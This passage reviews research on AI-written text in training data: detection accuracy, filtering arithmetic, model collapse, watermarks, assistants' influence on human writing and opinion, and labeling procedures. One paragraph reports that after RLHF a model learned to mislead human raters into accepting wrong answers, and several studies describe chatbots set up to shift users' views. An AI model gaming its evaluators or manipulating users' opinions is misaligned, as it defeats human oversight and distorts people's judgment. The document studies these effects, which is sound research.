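The best detectors make few mistakes on text that an AI wrote entirely. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English documents reliably known to be written by humans, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's maker, but Gemini's equally good result does not favor that company. Many of the documents could have been in the models' training data, but on 200 stories that appeared later, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction.

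AI-written text is harder to detect when a person contributed to it. In a sample of 860 documents, Gemini recognized AI prose in only 79% of the cases where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a similar pattern for scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged 64–80% of human-written abstracts that a model had refined, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. When a model wrote the abstract from the article alone, Pangram flagged more than 97% and GPTZero about 85%.

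These studies disagree on whether a detector is right to flag an abstract refined by AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* treats this as a possible false positive, whereas Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one of their datasets change a median of 2% of the words. Neither convention quite suits pretraining, where each word is a separate label. A lightly edited page contains mostly human labels, and deleting it wastes them. A developer might do better to filter passages instead of whole documents.

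A detector's false positive rate can depend on how "mixed" verdicts are treated. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives on university application essays from before ChatGPT when only "AI" verdicts counted. When "mixed" verdicts also counted and the required confidence was lower, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold.

Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar text. Visokay and colleagues used a free, openly available version of Pangram, which was nearly perfect on test data resembling its training set. It caught 72% of AI texts in a collection covering many other generators, mostly from 2023. It caught only 36% of non-English AI texts, and Binoculars caught 15%. The commercial Pangram 4 caught 71% of the same texts, so much of the free version's poor result comes from the detector rather than the languages.

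False positives also rose on real pages. The researchers had set the free detector's threshold to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022. The errors clustered by website, which suggests that page templates caused them. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period. A developer should therefore set the threshold using old pages from the same crawl and check it separately for each language and type of page.

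### What remains after filtering

If the developer deletes every flagged document, the AI share of what remains is

s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)(1 − p)]

If 40% of documents are AI-written and a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, the AI-written share after filtering is 6.3% when the detector catches 90% of AI-written documents and 25% when it catches 50%. In the feedback example with 26 companies (α = 0.7, β = 0.6), these shares would produce final errors of about 2% and 9%, compared with 16% without a filter. This comparison assumes that every AI-written document is a leak and that there are no other leaks.

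The false-positive rate hardly affects the remaining share. At a detection rate of 90%, raising p from 1% to 28.5% only changes the result from 6.3% to 8.5%, but the developer then throws away more than a quarter of the human text. Applying the formula to the free version of Pangram and the August 2026 web gives these results:

| Pages | AI share before | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AI share after |
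|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% | 72% | 4.5% | 12.5% |
| English and another language | 20.2% | 72% | 28.5% | 9.0% |
| No English | 17.0% | 36% | 1% (benchmark only) | 11.6% |

The detection rates come from older generators and from fully AI-written text, so they may not fit today's web. With the rates that Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini, the share on English-only pages would fall to 1.4% if all the AI text were fully AI-written, and to 9.5% if it were all human text that a model had reworked. The result depends as much on how people use AI to write as on the choice of detector.

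Combining detectors can reduce the amount of human text deleted by mistake. The free version of Pangram flagged between 9% and 13% of old pages containing English, depending on how central the site was in the web's network of links. Only 0.3% of such pages were flagged by both Pangram and Binoculars, because the two make unrelated mistakes on human text. Deleting a page only when both flag it would catch roughly 58% of AI text instead of 72%. If AI text made up 40% of the data before filtering, it would make up about 22% afterward instead of 17%, but hardly any human text would be lost.

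Even a perfect filter would not meet the counterfactual standard, because it removes AI-written posts without restoring what their authors would otherwise have written. Suppose 50 beginners and 50 experienced programmers would each have written a post comparing libraries A and B, with 70% of the beginners and 30% of the experienced programmers favoring B, or 50% overall. If 40 of the beginners and 10 of the experienced programmers instead let an assistant write their posts, perfect filtering leaves posts by 10 beginners and 40 experienced programmers. At the same rates, only 19 of these 50 posts favor B, which lowers its share from 50% to 38%.

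### What filtering costs

The most visible drawback of filtering is that it removes human-written text, and more from some writers than from others. Using the free version of Pangram to filter the August 2026 crawl would reduce the number of human-written bilingual pages from 83 to 62 for every 100 human-written English-only pages. A model trained on the filtered crawl would learn from fewer examples by people who write in more than one language.

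Earlier studies found that detectors flag non-native English writers more often than native ones, but these groups also differ in topic and type of writing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers with the same manuscripts after a native speaker had edited them. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 freely available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars, one of these detectors, flagged almost nothing. Four simple statistical detectors flagged nearly everything, which reflects their default thresholds more than the writers.

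Editing by a native speaker had no consistent effect. It raised the false-positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%, and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. The study shows that some detectors respond to style even when authorship and content stay the same, and that a developer can avoid most of this harm by choosing the detector carefully. It doesn't measure a gap between native and non-native writers, because all the original authors were non-native.

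The cost of screening web text depends on the detector. Desai and colleagues put the price of classifying 1,000 documents, averaging 751 words each, at $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. An average Common Crawl snapshot has 1.59 billion pages with enough text to classify. If those pages were of similar length, classifying them all would cost about $43 million with Sol and $600 million with Pangram at list prices. The free version of Pangram processed 30 pages a second in Visokay and colleagues' study. At that speed, one copy would take 20 months to process a snapshot, and 100 copies would take about six days. A developer could run a cheap detector on every page and pay for a better one only in doubtful cases.

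According to *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026), developers' approaches to AI-written text include data cleaning, watermarking, policies on synthetic data and, in some cases, "blissful ignorance". DeepSeek said that the web pages it trained on contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so a developer can know about such text and still train on it. Some routine cleaning steps also affect AI text without targeting it. Deduplication removes near-identical documents, which helps when many people paste the same answer. Quality filters often keep text with low perplexity, which AI text tends to have, so they could raise its share.

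### Model collapse is a different harm

Most filtering experiments are meant to prevent model collapse, the loss of variety that occurs when models train repeatedly on generated text. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) explains it with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is a 16% chance that you never roll a 2. If that happens and you make a new die whose probabilities match those ten rolls, the new die can never produce a 2. Language models lose rare words and opinions in much the same way, because each generation learns from a finite sample of the previous generation's text. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves for two simple statistical models that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or old data stay in the training set.

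Collapse can happen in a laboratory even if nobody outside reads the model's answers, whereas deployment influence requires readers and can leave the variety of their writing intact. If an assistant persuades many programmers to praise library A in their own words, the next corpus may be as varied as before but still misrepresent what they would have thought without the assistant. Preventing collapse in an experiment therefore doesn't necessarily bring the labels closer to the counterfactual standard.

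The most relevant experiment mixed human and AI-written text and hid which was which. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) gave two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, the first half of Wikipedia passages and had each model write the second half. They trained the next generation of each model on a mixture of these continuations and the human originals, and repeated this for nine generations after the first. A classifier estimated the probability q that each passage was AI-written, and they drew training passages with a weight proportional to (1 − q)^b. The exponent b corrected for the classifier's tendency to label too much text as AI-written. No passage could appear more than ten times.

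When models trained on all the text with equal weight, their performance declined from one generation to the next. Weighting the text by the detector's output prevented this. With equal amounts of human and generated text, the weighting reduced the final models' perplexity by 1.5% to 26%, depending on the model and how it generated text. The detector was 95% accurate on familiar kinds of text but 86% accurate on four new kinds of text and an unfamiliar model, GPT-4, so the benefit might be smaller on the open web.

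Surprisingly, detector weighting also beat training on the human passages alone, which are all that a perfect filter would have kept. This may be because the weighted sample was larger. The best model in this experiment had trained on some generated text, so a developer who tunes a filter for model quality might stop well short of removing all AI text.

*No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) selects among texts that are all AI-written. Its filter estimates a text's entropy rate, a measure of how much new information each word adds. At each position in a text of n words, the filter finds the length of the shortest phrase starting there that has not appeared earlier in the text. The estimate is n log₂ n divided by the sum of these lengths, so a repetitive text gets a low score. The calculation needs no language model and takes less than a hundredth of a second for 1,500 words.

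Mitchell compared the entropy-rate filter with one that keeps texts for which the generating model was most uncertain about each next word. The second filter closely resembles surplexity filtering, an existing method that keeps texts a model predicts badly. In each of six generations, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 80 documents and trained on 40 of them. Compared with random selection, the entropy-rate filter led to 42% more distinct three-word phrases, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition. The uncertainty filter improved these measures by only 7%, 4% and 3%, and none of these improvements was statistically significant. After one round of training, the model was about equally uncertain on all its documents, so the uncertainty filter had almost no differences to select on.

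Neither filter prevented reasoning from getting worse. Accuracy on a test of everyday inference fell from 73% to about 65% however the documents were selected. The entropy-rate filter preserved variety, but all the training documents were AI text throughout, so it made no progress toward the counterfactual standard, which it was not designed to meet.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to provenance filtering because it compares a corpus with text from before generative AI. It scores each batch of documents on the variety of its vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. It then combines these scores into a single distance from the older text, allowing for overlap between the measures. To set the threshold, it repeatedly samples a second set of clean documents and records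 how far the samples fall from the older text by chance. The developer then removes the most suspicious batches until the rest of the corpus is below the threshold.

Using a second set of documents to set the threshold reduced false positives. When the researchers set the threshold from the same 15 documents that defined the reference, they wrongly flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples, against a target of 5%. With 100 separate documents, the rate was 4.4% for all three. But these samples came from templates, not from real contracts or patient notes.

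In a small removal test, Myakala and colleagues hid eight invented facts in a corpus that was 70% AI text or repetitive filler. The model learned most or all of the facts without filtering, so there was no damage to repair. Removing up to 60% of the batches did no harm, but at 75% the filter began deleting the facts. A developer who overestimates the AI share could likewise delete useful text, on a larger scale.

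### When some AI text does no lasting harm

Hardt proves that a model can recover from its errors even if a filter lets some AI text through. Let P* be the probabilities of the next word in clean human text, and Pₜ the probabilities that the model gives after t rounds of retraining. If a fraction λ of each training set is the latest model's own output and the rest is clean, then

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*)

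Each round multiplies the error by λ, the AI share. After two rounds, 16% of the original error remains with a 40% AI share, compared with 0.4% with the 6.3% share that a good filter leaves. The error still shrinks toward zero if the share varies, even if clean data becomes scarcer over time, provided that the clean fractions of all rounds add up to infinity.

Recovery is slower if the developer keeps all old data, because the original errors stay in the pool. If every round adds r units of clean text and g units of generated text, the remaining error after t rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to t raised to the power −r/(r + g). The following figures assume that the initial pool is as large as each later addition:

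| Rounds | 40% AI, new data only | 6.3% AI, new data only | 40% AI, old data kept | 6.3% AI, old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 6.3% | 70% | 53% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.4% | 56% | 37% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.0001% | 38% | 19% |

Old human text is still worth keeping. The slow recovery comes from errors in the initial pool, and a pool of clean text has no such errors. Ott's result shows that keeping old data also protects against collapse. Hardt's model cannot show collapse because it assumes unlimited data. In his model, an AI share of 100% leaves the probabilities unchanged.

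The result also requires the model's published text to reflect its probabilities. It doesn't when an assistant names only its first choice, as in the earlier example of libraries A and B. If clean text favors A 45% of the time and the assistant always names A, then with a 40% AI share, A appears in 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 100% = 67% of the next corpus. A filter that detects 50% of AI text leaves an AI share of 25%, and A still appears 59% of the time. With a 90% detection rate, A's share falls to 48%, and the next assistant correctly names B. A loses its majority when the AI share falls below about 9%. When two answers are nearly tied, a somewhat better filter can therefore determine whether an error persists.

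### A model's own text and other models' text

Filtering out all AI text removes more than model-level independence requires, since text from a competitor's model could stay. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the company whose model wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon correctly identified 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model tested identified more than 35% of texts from eight other developers. The models usually mistook text from Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. This may be because some developers train on other companies' outputs.

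A developer could also compare the corpus with logs of its own model's answers. This identifies exact matches with near certainty, but a match doesn't prove that anyone copied the model. Racca and colleagues study the problem in an abstract game, where a generator sees examples of an unknown language mixed with its own earlier outputs, some of them wrong. If a fixed number of genuine examples is enough for every language under consideration, the generator can safely ignore its earlier outputs, provided it restricts what it produces at the start. Under weaker guarantees, there are families of languages that a generator can master only if its own outputs aren't mixed in, because a genuine example may appear only after the generator has produced the same string. In the library case, a programmer may independently write "A will be the most used" after the assistant has said so a million times,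 and a filter based on logs would discard her judgment.

Druck and Smith provide evidence that a model's own text particularly influences its later answers. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an assistant searches for documents and bases its answer on them. Using 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, they turned the model's answers into articles, added these to the documents it could use, and asked again. They ran 1,528 simulations in three versions that differed in how quickly the new articles displaced the originals. In 79.6% of the simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen without the model's own articles.

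One article was often enough to start the process. In a version with 101 comparison questions, such as which restaurants in a city are best, the share with uniform answers rose from 3% to 23% after the experimenters replaced a single source. The models also cited their own articles more often than other sources, including other AI-written ones, even when the quality was similar. The effect is probably weaker on the real web, because the simulations left out new human writing and each article answered exactly the question the model would face.

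The starting documents for the OpenAI models were sources that ChatGPT had cited. Using the detector GPTZero, Druck and Smith classed 38.9% of these as AI-written in January 2026, and 42.7% of a new set in June. They counted GPTZero's "mixed" verdict as AI, which can inflate the figures. Still, many of the sources are AI-written, and filtering the training data does not stop the deployed assistant from reading its own earlier claims during a search and repeating those claims to users, who may then publish them again.

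### Watermark traces in a trained model

A developer that watermarks its assistant can check afterward whether the assistant's text got past the filter. The watermark makes the assistant use certain words slightly more often after certain phrases, and a secret key determines which words, called green words, are favored. A model trained on enough watermarked text picks up the same slight preference. To test for this, the holder of the key has the new model continue many unmarked passages and counts the green words. If 51% of 100,000 words are green instead of the expected 50%, the excess is 6.3 standard deviations, far too large for chance.

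The tester should count each phrase only once, since repetitions are not independent evidence, and should run the same test on a model that has never seen marked text for comparison. The new model must not add a watermark of its own. Model-written reference answers used in tuning can also carry the mark, and they leave a trace that didn't come from the public web. Testing the model after pretraining, before any tuning, avoids mistaking that trace for one from the web.

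A clear trace shows that marked text entered training, but it doesn't show which documents the text came from or whether they changed any of the model's answers. Finding no trace is weaker evidence, because a small amount of marked text may leave a preference too faint to measure. The test also cannot detect the assistant's influence on what people write in their own words.

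## Influence that remains in text written by people

Even a perfect detector would sort pages by who wrote them, whereas the counterfactual standard concerns what caused their content. A filter built on it would keep the post of the programmer who believed an assistant's forecast and repeated it in her own words. It would also delete some opinions that no assistant had influenced. Suppose another programmer chooses library B after a month of testing, dictates his conclusions and has an assistant turn them into a blog post. The filter would delete the post because the assistant worded it, even though he would have published the same verdict without the assistant.

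A filter also can't restore text that people never wrote because an assistant had already answered their question. Researchers have measured both effects, with mixed results.

### What people pick up from assistants

Vocabulary provides the clearest evidence, because early versions of ChatGPT strongly favored certain words, such as "delve". *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests for these words in speech, because a writer may have pasted them without absorbing them. The study now covers 824,634 English podcast episodes, published up to April 2026, that passed a screen for unscripted conversation. For each word, it uses a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words ChatGPT doesn't favor whose combined use followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The control estimates how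 common the word would have been without ChatGPT, which is the counterfactual standard applied to a single word.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its control between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 rose and 8 fell, although only 13 of the rises and 2 of the falls were statistically clear. "Delve" later dropped to 15% below its control, after it became known as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models began to use it less. The drop doesn't remove ChatGPT's influence from the text, because someone who avoids a word that ChatGPT overused is still speaking differently than she would have without ChatGPT.

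Yakura's team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23%, and only 15 had noticed the pattern. The players were tested only minutes after the game, so the experiment didn't measure how long the habit lasts. Yakura and colleagues conclude that developers can no longer treat human language as an independent reference point for training data.

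An assistant can also shift people's opinions, which matters more than whether they say "mug" or "cup". Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant shifted both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a later survey.

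A detector might catch some of those posts, because the writers could accept the assistant's sentences. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two larger experiments, with 2,582 participants, on topics including the death penalty. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, opinions moved almost half a point toward the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of its suggestions. Their essays contained no AI-written words for a detector to find. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they saw the suggestions, did not reduce the effect.

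It is less clear how long such changes last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and was 7.0 two weeks later. However, the chatbot always argued against the participant's side of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle when people repeat them, which could explain the change. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out, but the sample is small.

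*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found much more fading. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on attitudes was still statistically significant, but only about 14% of it remained. In a study of charitable giving, they detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation may therefore leave little trace in what someone writes the following year. But people who consult an assistant every day may write soon after a conversation, before its effect has faded.

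In all these opinion experiments, the researchers instructed the AI to take a side or to persuade. The experiments show that an assistant can change what people think, but not how much ordinary answers do so. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to normal use in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They randomly gave 55 of 100 writers access to a language model, to use as they liked, for an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But the writers decided how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

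In a second test, the researchers asked models to revise student essays from 2021. The models changed the meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and the edited version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. Detectors often miss light edits like this, and the edited essay then enters the training corpus as the student's own opinion.

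### Text that people no longer write

Suppose that without AI, people would post 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones on a public forum. If assistants now answer 80 of the easy questions and 20 of the hard ones privately, people post only 20 easy questions and 80 hard ones. The share of easy questions falls from 50% to 20%. Even a perfect filter for AI-written text would not change this, because people wrote all the remaining posts.

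In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that questions on Stack Overflow, a large question-and-answer site for programmers, became more advanced after ChatGPT's release. They drew on more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and used an AI model to grade a sample of 54,600 by difficulty. Basic questions averaged 33.5% of the total before the release and made up about 6.7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Because the site bans AI-generated posts, most of this change probably reflects what people chose to ask, though the site can't enforce the ban perfectly.

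Topics that were common before ChatGPT also lost share to rare ones. The researchers found no similar shift in the same analysis of 2019 to 2022. They also claim that easy questions disappeared mainly from topics with plenty of existing data, but the evidence for this is weaker. The trend in the share of basic questions steepened by 0.13 percentage points a week for common tags and 0.11 for rare ones. These changes are almost the same size, and rare tags have far fewer questions, which could explain why only the change for common tags was statistically significant.

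A smaller forum shows why it is hard to attribute a decline to AI. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on a site for Ethereum blockchain developers fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. But the number had also fallen by 64% during the cryptocurrency downturn of 2018 to 2020, and another downturn began in 2022. The site's data can't separate the effect of the second downturn from that of the arrival of AI assistants.

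People kept asking for help on Reddit after ChatGPT launched, at least at first. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 communities for practical advice, such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities, using the six months from December 2022 and the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They also repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found false "effects" as large as those in earlier studies, because the communities' trends already differed. For example, communities for casual curiosity shrank by 18% after the launch but had been shrinking at about that rate before it. The main comparison covers only ChatGPT's first six months, so it can't rule out a later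 decline.

The evidence for missing text is strongest in programming, and elsewhere the concern is mostly a prediction. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that if assistants answer every question directly, websites will lose the visitors, donations and advertising income that give people a reason to publish.

A developer might try to restore the old proportions by weighting the remaining posts. In the example with 100 questions of each kind, each easy question would get a weight of 5 and each hard one 1.25. This works only if the 20 remaining easy questions resemble the 80 missing ones, which they probably don't. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* treats each question posted after 2022 as a need that an assistant did not meet. If so, weighting would increase the influence of cases where assistants failed and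 still leave out those where they succeeded.

The damage may be smaller than the lost volume suggests, because many old answers to easy questions are still online. The loss matters more when the right answer changes, or when a developer measures popularity by forum activity. If assistants handle most questions about library A because it is well documented, A will appear to be losing users, which biases the measure against the library that the assistant recommends.

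### Why a perfect filter can leave the final error unchanged

Missing text is hard to put into a formula, but Hardt's model of feedback can include human-written text that the assistant has influenced. The following calculation extends that model and does not come from any of the papers.

As before, f is the clean value and h the deployed model's prediction. Suppose an AI wrote 40% of the corpus and that this text repeats h exactly. People wrote the other 60%. Of the human text, 70% is clean, and the remaining 30% comes from people whom the assistant has influenced. Their text averages 0.7f + 0.6h, the same response as in the simulation with 26 companies. Human text as a whole then averages

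0.7f + 0.3(0.7f + 0.6h) = 0.91f + 0.18h

and the whole corpus averages

0.4h + 0.6(0.91f + 0.18h) = 0.546f + 0.508h

Without a filter, setting this equal to h gives a limit of 0.546f / (1 − 0.508) = 1.11f. With a perfect filter, only the human average counts, and the limit is 0.91f / (1 − 0.18) = 1.11f, so the final error is 11% in both cases.

Text that exactly repeats the model's predictions slows change in them without pulling them up or down, so the human text alone determines where they settle. In the earlier example where a filter reduced the final error from 16% to about 2%, the AI-written text overshot just as the companies' profits did, and all the human text was free of the AI's influence.

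Filtering does make the predictions settle sooner. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the final value by 0.508 without a filter, and by 0.232 with a filter that leaves 6.3% AI text. The distance falls below 1% of its starting size in seven rounds without the filter and four with it. Whether this helps depends on the first model. Here are the predictions for a true value of 6:

| Rounds of retraining | First model predicts 9, no filter | First model predicts 9, filter | First model predicts 6, no filter | First model predicts 6, filter |
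|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 7.85 | 7.20 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| 2 | 7.26 | 6.78 | 6.49 | 6.62 |
| 4 | 6.81 | 6.67 | 6.61 | 6.66 |
| Limit | 6.66 | 6.66 | 6.66 | 6.66 |

With the filter, a model that starts far too high improves faster, but one that starts out correct also becomes wrong faster. To lower the limit, the developer has to reduce the influenced share of human text. If that share were 10% instead of 30%, the final error would be 3.2%.

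The calculation assumes unlimited data. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) proves a related result for finite samples when every round adds new real and AI text and keeps all the old data. Apart from a logarithmic factor in one borderline case, the error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t raised to the power −p or −r, whichever is slower. The exponent r is the share of real data, and p measures how quickly the learning method improves with more clean data. If p is 0.5, a real share of 30% slows this rate but a share of 60% does not. If the real data come from a fixed, biased source, the models converge to that source instead of the truth.

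As in the 11% example, AI text affects the speed and biased human text sets the limit. The match isn't exact, because AI-influenced human text changes with each new model. If a developer discards old data and trains on small samples, AI text can also cause collapse, so filtering it out can help prevent collapse as well as increase the speed.

The result also changes if people publish only the AI answers they like. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model this selection. In each round, users see several outputs and keep one, usually one that suits their preferences. The developer trains the next model on what they kept, and the users' preferences drift toward the new model's typical output. If the developer trains only on these selections, an output with a large enough early advantage becomes the only one the model produces,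 and users come to prefer it. Adding enough data from a fixed reference source makes the process reach the same outcome regardless of where it started.

That outcome can still differ from the reference data. Suppose clean human text favors library A 45% of the time. Each user gets two drafts and, when only one favors A, publishes that one 70% of the time. If preferences stay constant and 40% of the text is AI-written, A's share settles at 52%. With a filter that leaves 6.3% AI text, it settles at 46%, so B keeps the majority it has in the clean text. Filtering improves the final result because users' choices have made the published AI text unrepresentative of the model's output. Wei and colleagues also rely on reference data that the AI never influences, which is hard to obtain if users' preferences drift as they do in the mathematical model.

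Text from other companies' assistants also violates the assumption of exact copying. Suppose half the AI text in the 11% example comes from a competitor whose model always predicts 9 when the truth is 6. Without a filter, the developer's own model settles at 7.34, an error of 22%. Removing all AI text brings the error back to 11%. A filter therefore helps more against other models' mistakes than against exact copies of the developer's own model's output.

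### Recording the source instead of deleting the text

A developer can also keep a text and record who said it, where and when. Bengio and colleagues call this contextualization. In their design, a blogger's forecast that A will win enters the data as the blogger's claim, not as a fact. The model also has to estimate whether A will win, a hidden variable that could explain why the blogger wrote this. Another explanation might be that the blogger had asked an assistant who would win.

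The distinction matters most when many people make the same claim. Suppose A and B seem equally likely to win, and then ten bloggers predict A. If each is right 60% of the time and they judged independently, the probability of A rises to 98%. If all ten repeated the answer of one assistant that is right 60% of the time, it rises only to 60%. A model trained only to predict the next word learns that people often name A, but has no separate place to record why. With sources and dates, a model could in principle learn that similar claims became common soon after an assistant's release and treat them as partly the same evidence. It could also give more weight to reliable authors, and rule out copying from the assistant in posts that predate it.

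Tags can't record what nobody knows, such as which answers a blogger read before writing or what people would have posted if no assistant had been available. Dates can show that human text has changed since deployment, but not why. In the 11% example, if the first model correctly predicts 6, human text averages 6 before deployment and 6.54 afterward. The model would still have to distinguish an increase caused by the assistant from a rise in the true value.

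The proposal is also far from a working method. Bengio's team lists requirements that the tagged data must meet but gives no finished algorithm for producing it. They assume the model will learn to judge the truth of claims even in informal subjects, where it sees almost no verified facts, and they acknowledge that this needs testing. Their design rules out starting from a pretrained language model, so a developer would have to train a new one from scratch.

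Some developers already use simpler tags for other reasons. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model whose developers put a short line before each training text, giving its type, language, subject area and source, to make training more efficient. *MAPLE* (2026) found that keeping web addresses and country information in news data modestly but consistently improved performance on questions whose answers depend on location. It suggests adding publication dates to help a model identify which year's president a text refers to. Dates would also distinguish text published before an assistant's release from text published after it.

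Such tags can help with influenced text only if the model learns which sources to trust. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) suggests that models can learn this without explicit instruction. But in experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with tags were less accurate at inferring hidden meaning from short prompts, though they did better on later tasks when the prompts were long. Since many users type a single short question, a developer would need to test a model trained with tags on short, untagged questions before relying on it.

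## Labelers who never see the deployed answer

Filters and tags deal with text that people have already written. A developer can also use held-out labeling, which means paying people for new labels and hiding the deployed assistant's answer from them while they work. How much influence this keeps out depends on what the labelers see instead.

### Three procedures

In the strictest procedure, the labeler sees only the question and writes a reference answer. A computer stores the model's answer, and nobody opens it until the reference answer is final. This meets Dai's condition of independent labeling. Suppose the question is whether library A or B suits a small web project, and the labeler writes "B". If somebody swapped the stored answer for a different one, she would still write "B", so her label has answer-level independence.

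If the reference is a number or a name, a program can score the model's sealed answer against it. If the reference is a page of legal advice, somebody has to read the model's answer to decide whether the two agree, and that answer may influence the score even though it didn't influence the reference. The developer can avoid this problem by training the model to reproduce the reference, because then nobody has to compare the two.

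The second procedure is the usual one in preference tuning, where the labeler picks the better of two candidate answers. The developer can keep deployed answers out by sampling both candidates from the model in training. But the labeler is then judging text that this model wrote, so independent labeling fails, and therefore so do all three grades of independence. If both candidates recommend A, the labeler can only record which recommendation of A she prefers. The model in training is also likely to share many of the deployed model's mistakes, since developers often build one from the other.

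A candidate can also win by being persuasive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports how well people judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning. On a question-answering task, the raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0%. With a more general reward, the error rate rose less, from 40.8% to 48.2%, and on programming tasks it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The raters made these errors because they were reading answers from a model that had learned to win approval, which can happen without a deployed assistant.

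In the third procedure, experts write a scoring guide from the question alone, before any model has answered it, and others use the guide to grade the answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built such guides for Chinese legal questions in *LexRubric*. For each question, experts wrote a reference answer and then a list of requirements, 19 on average. Each requirement covers one thing, is judged yes or no, and is worth between −10 and 10 points. The guide has answer-level independence for the same reason a reference answer does. The score is less protected because the grader reads the model's answer, but it is harder to mislead a grader about one specific fact than about which of two essays is better.

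The problem with this procedure is that people often don't know what they want until they have seen some answers. As one participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The paper uses the term "criteria drift" for the way graders add criteria when they see a new kind of bad answer and reinterpret old criteria to fit what the model does.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria before and after reading a model's answers. Beforehand, the nutrition experts wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable. Afterward they wrote an average of 4.2 each, while their criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Some of the new criteria corrected errors in the answers. Others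 required features that the answers already had, such as a bulleted list.

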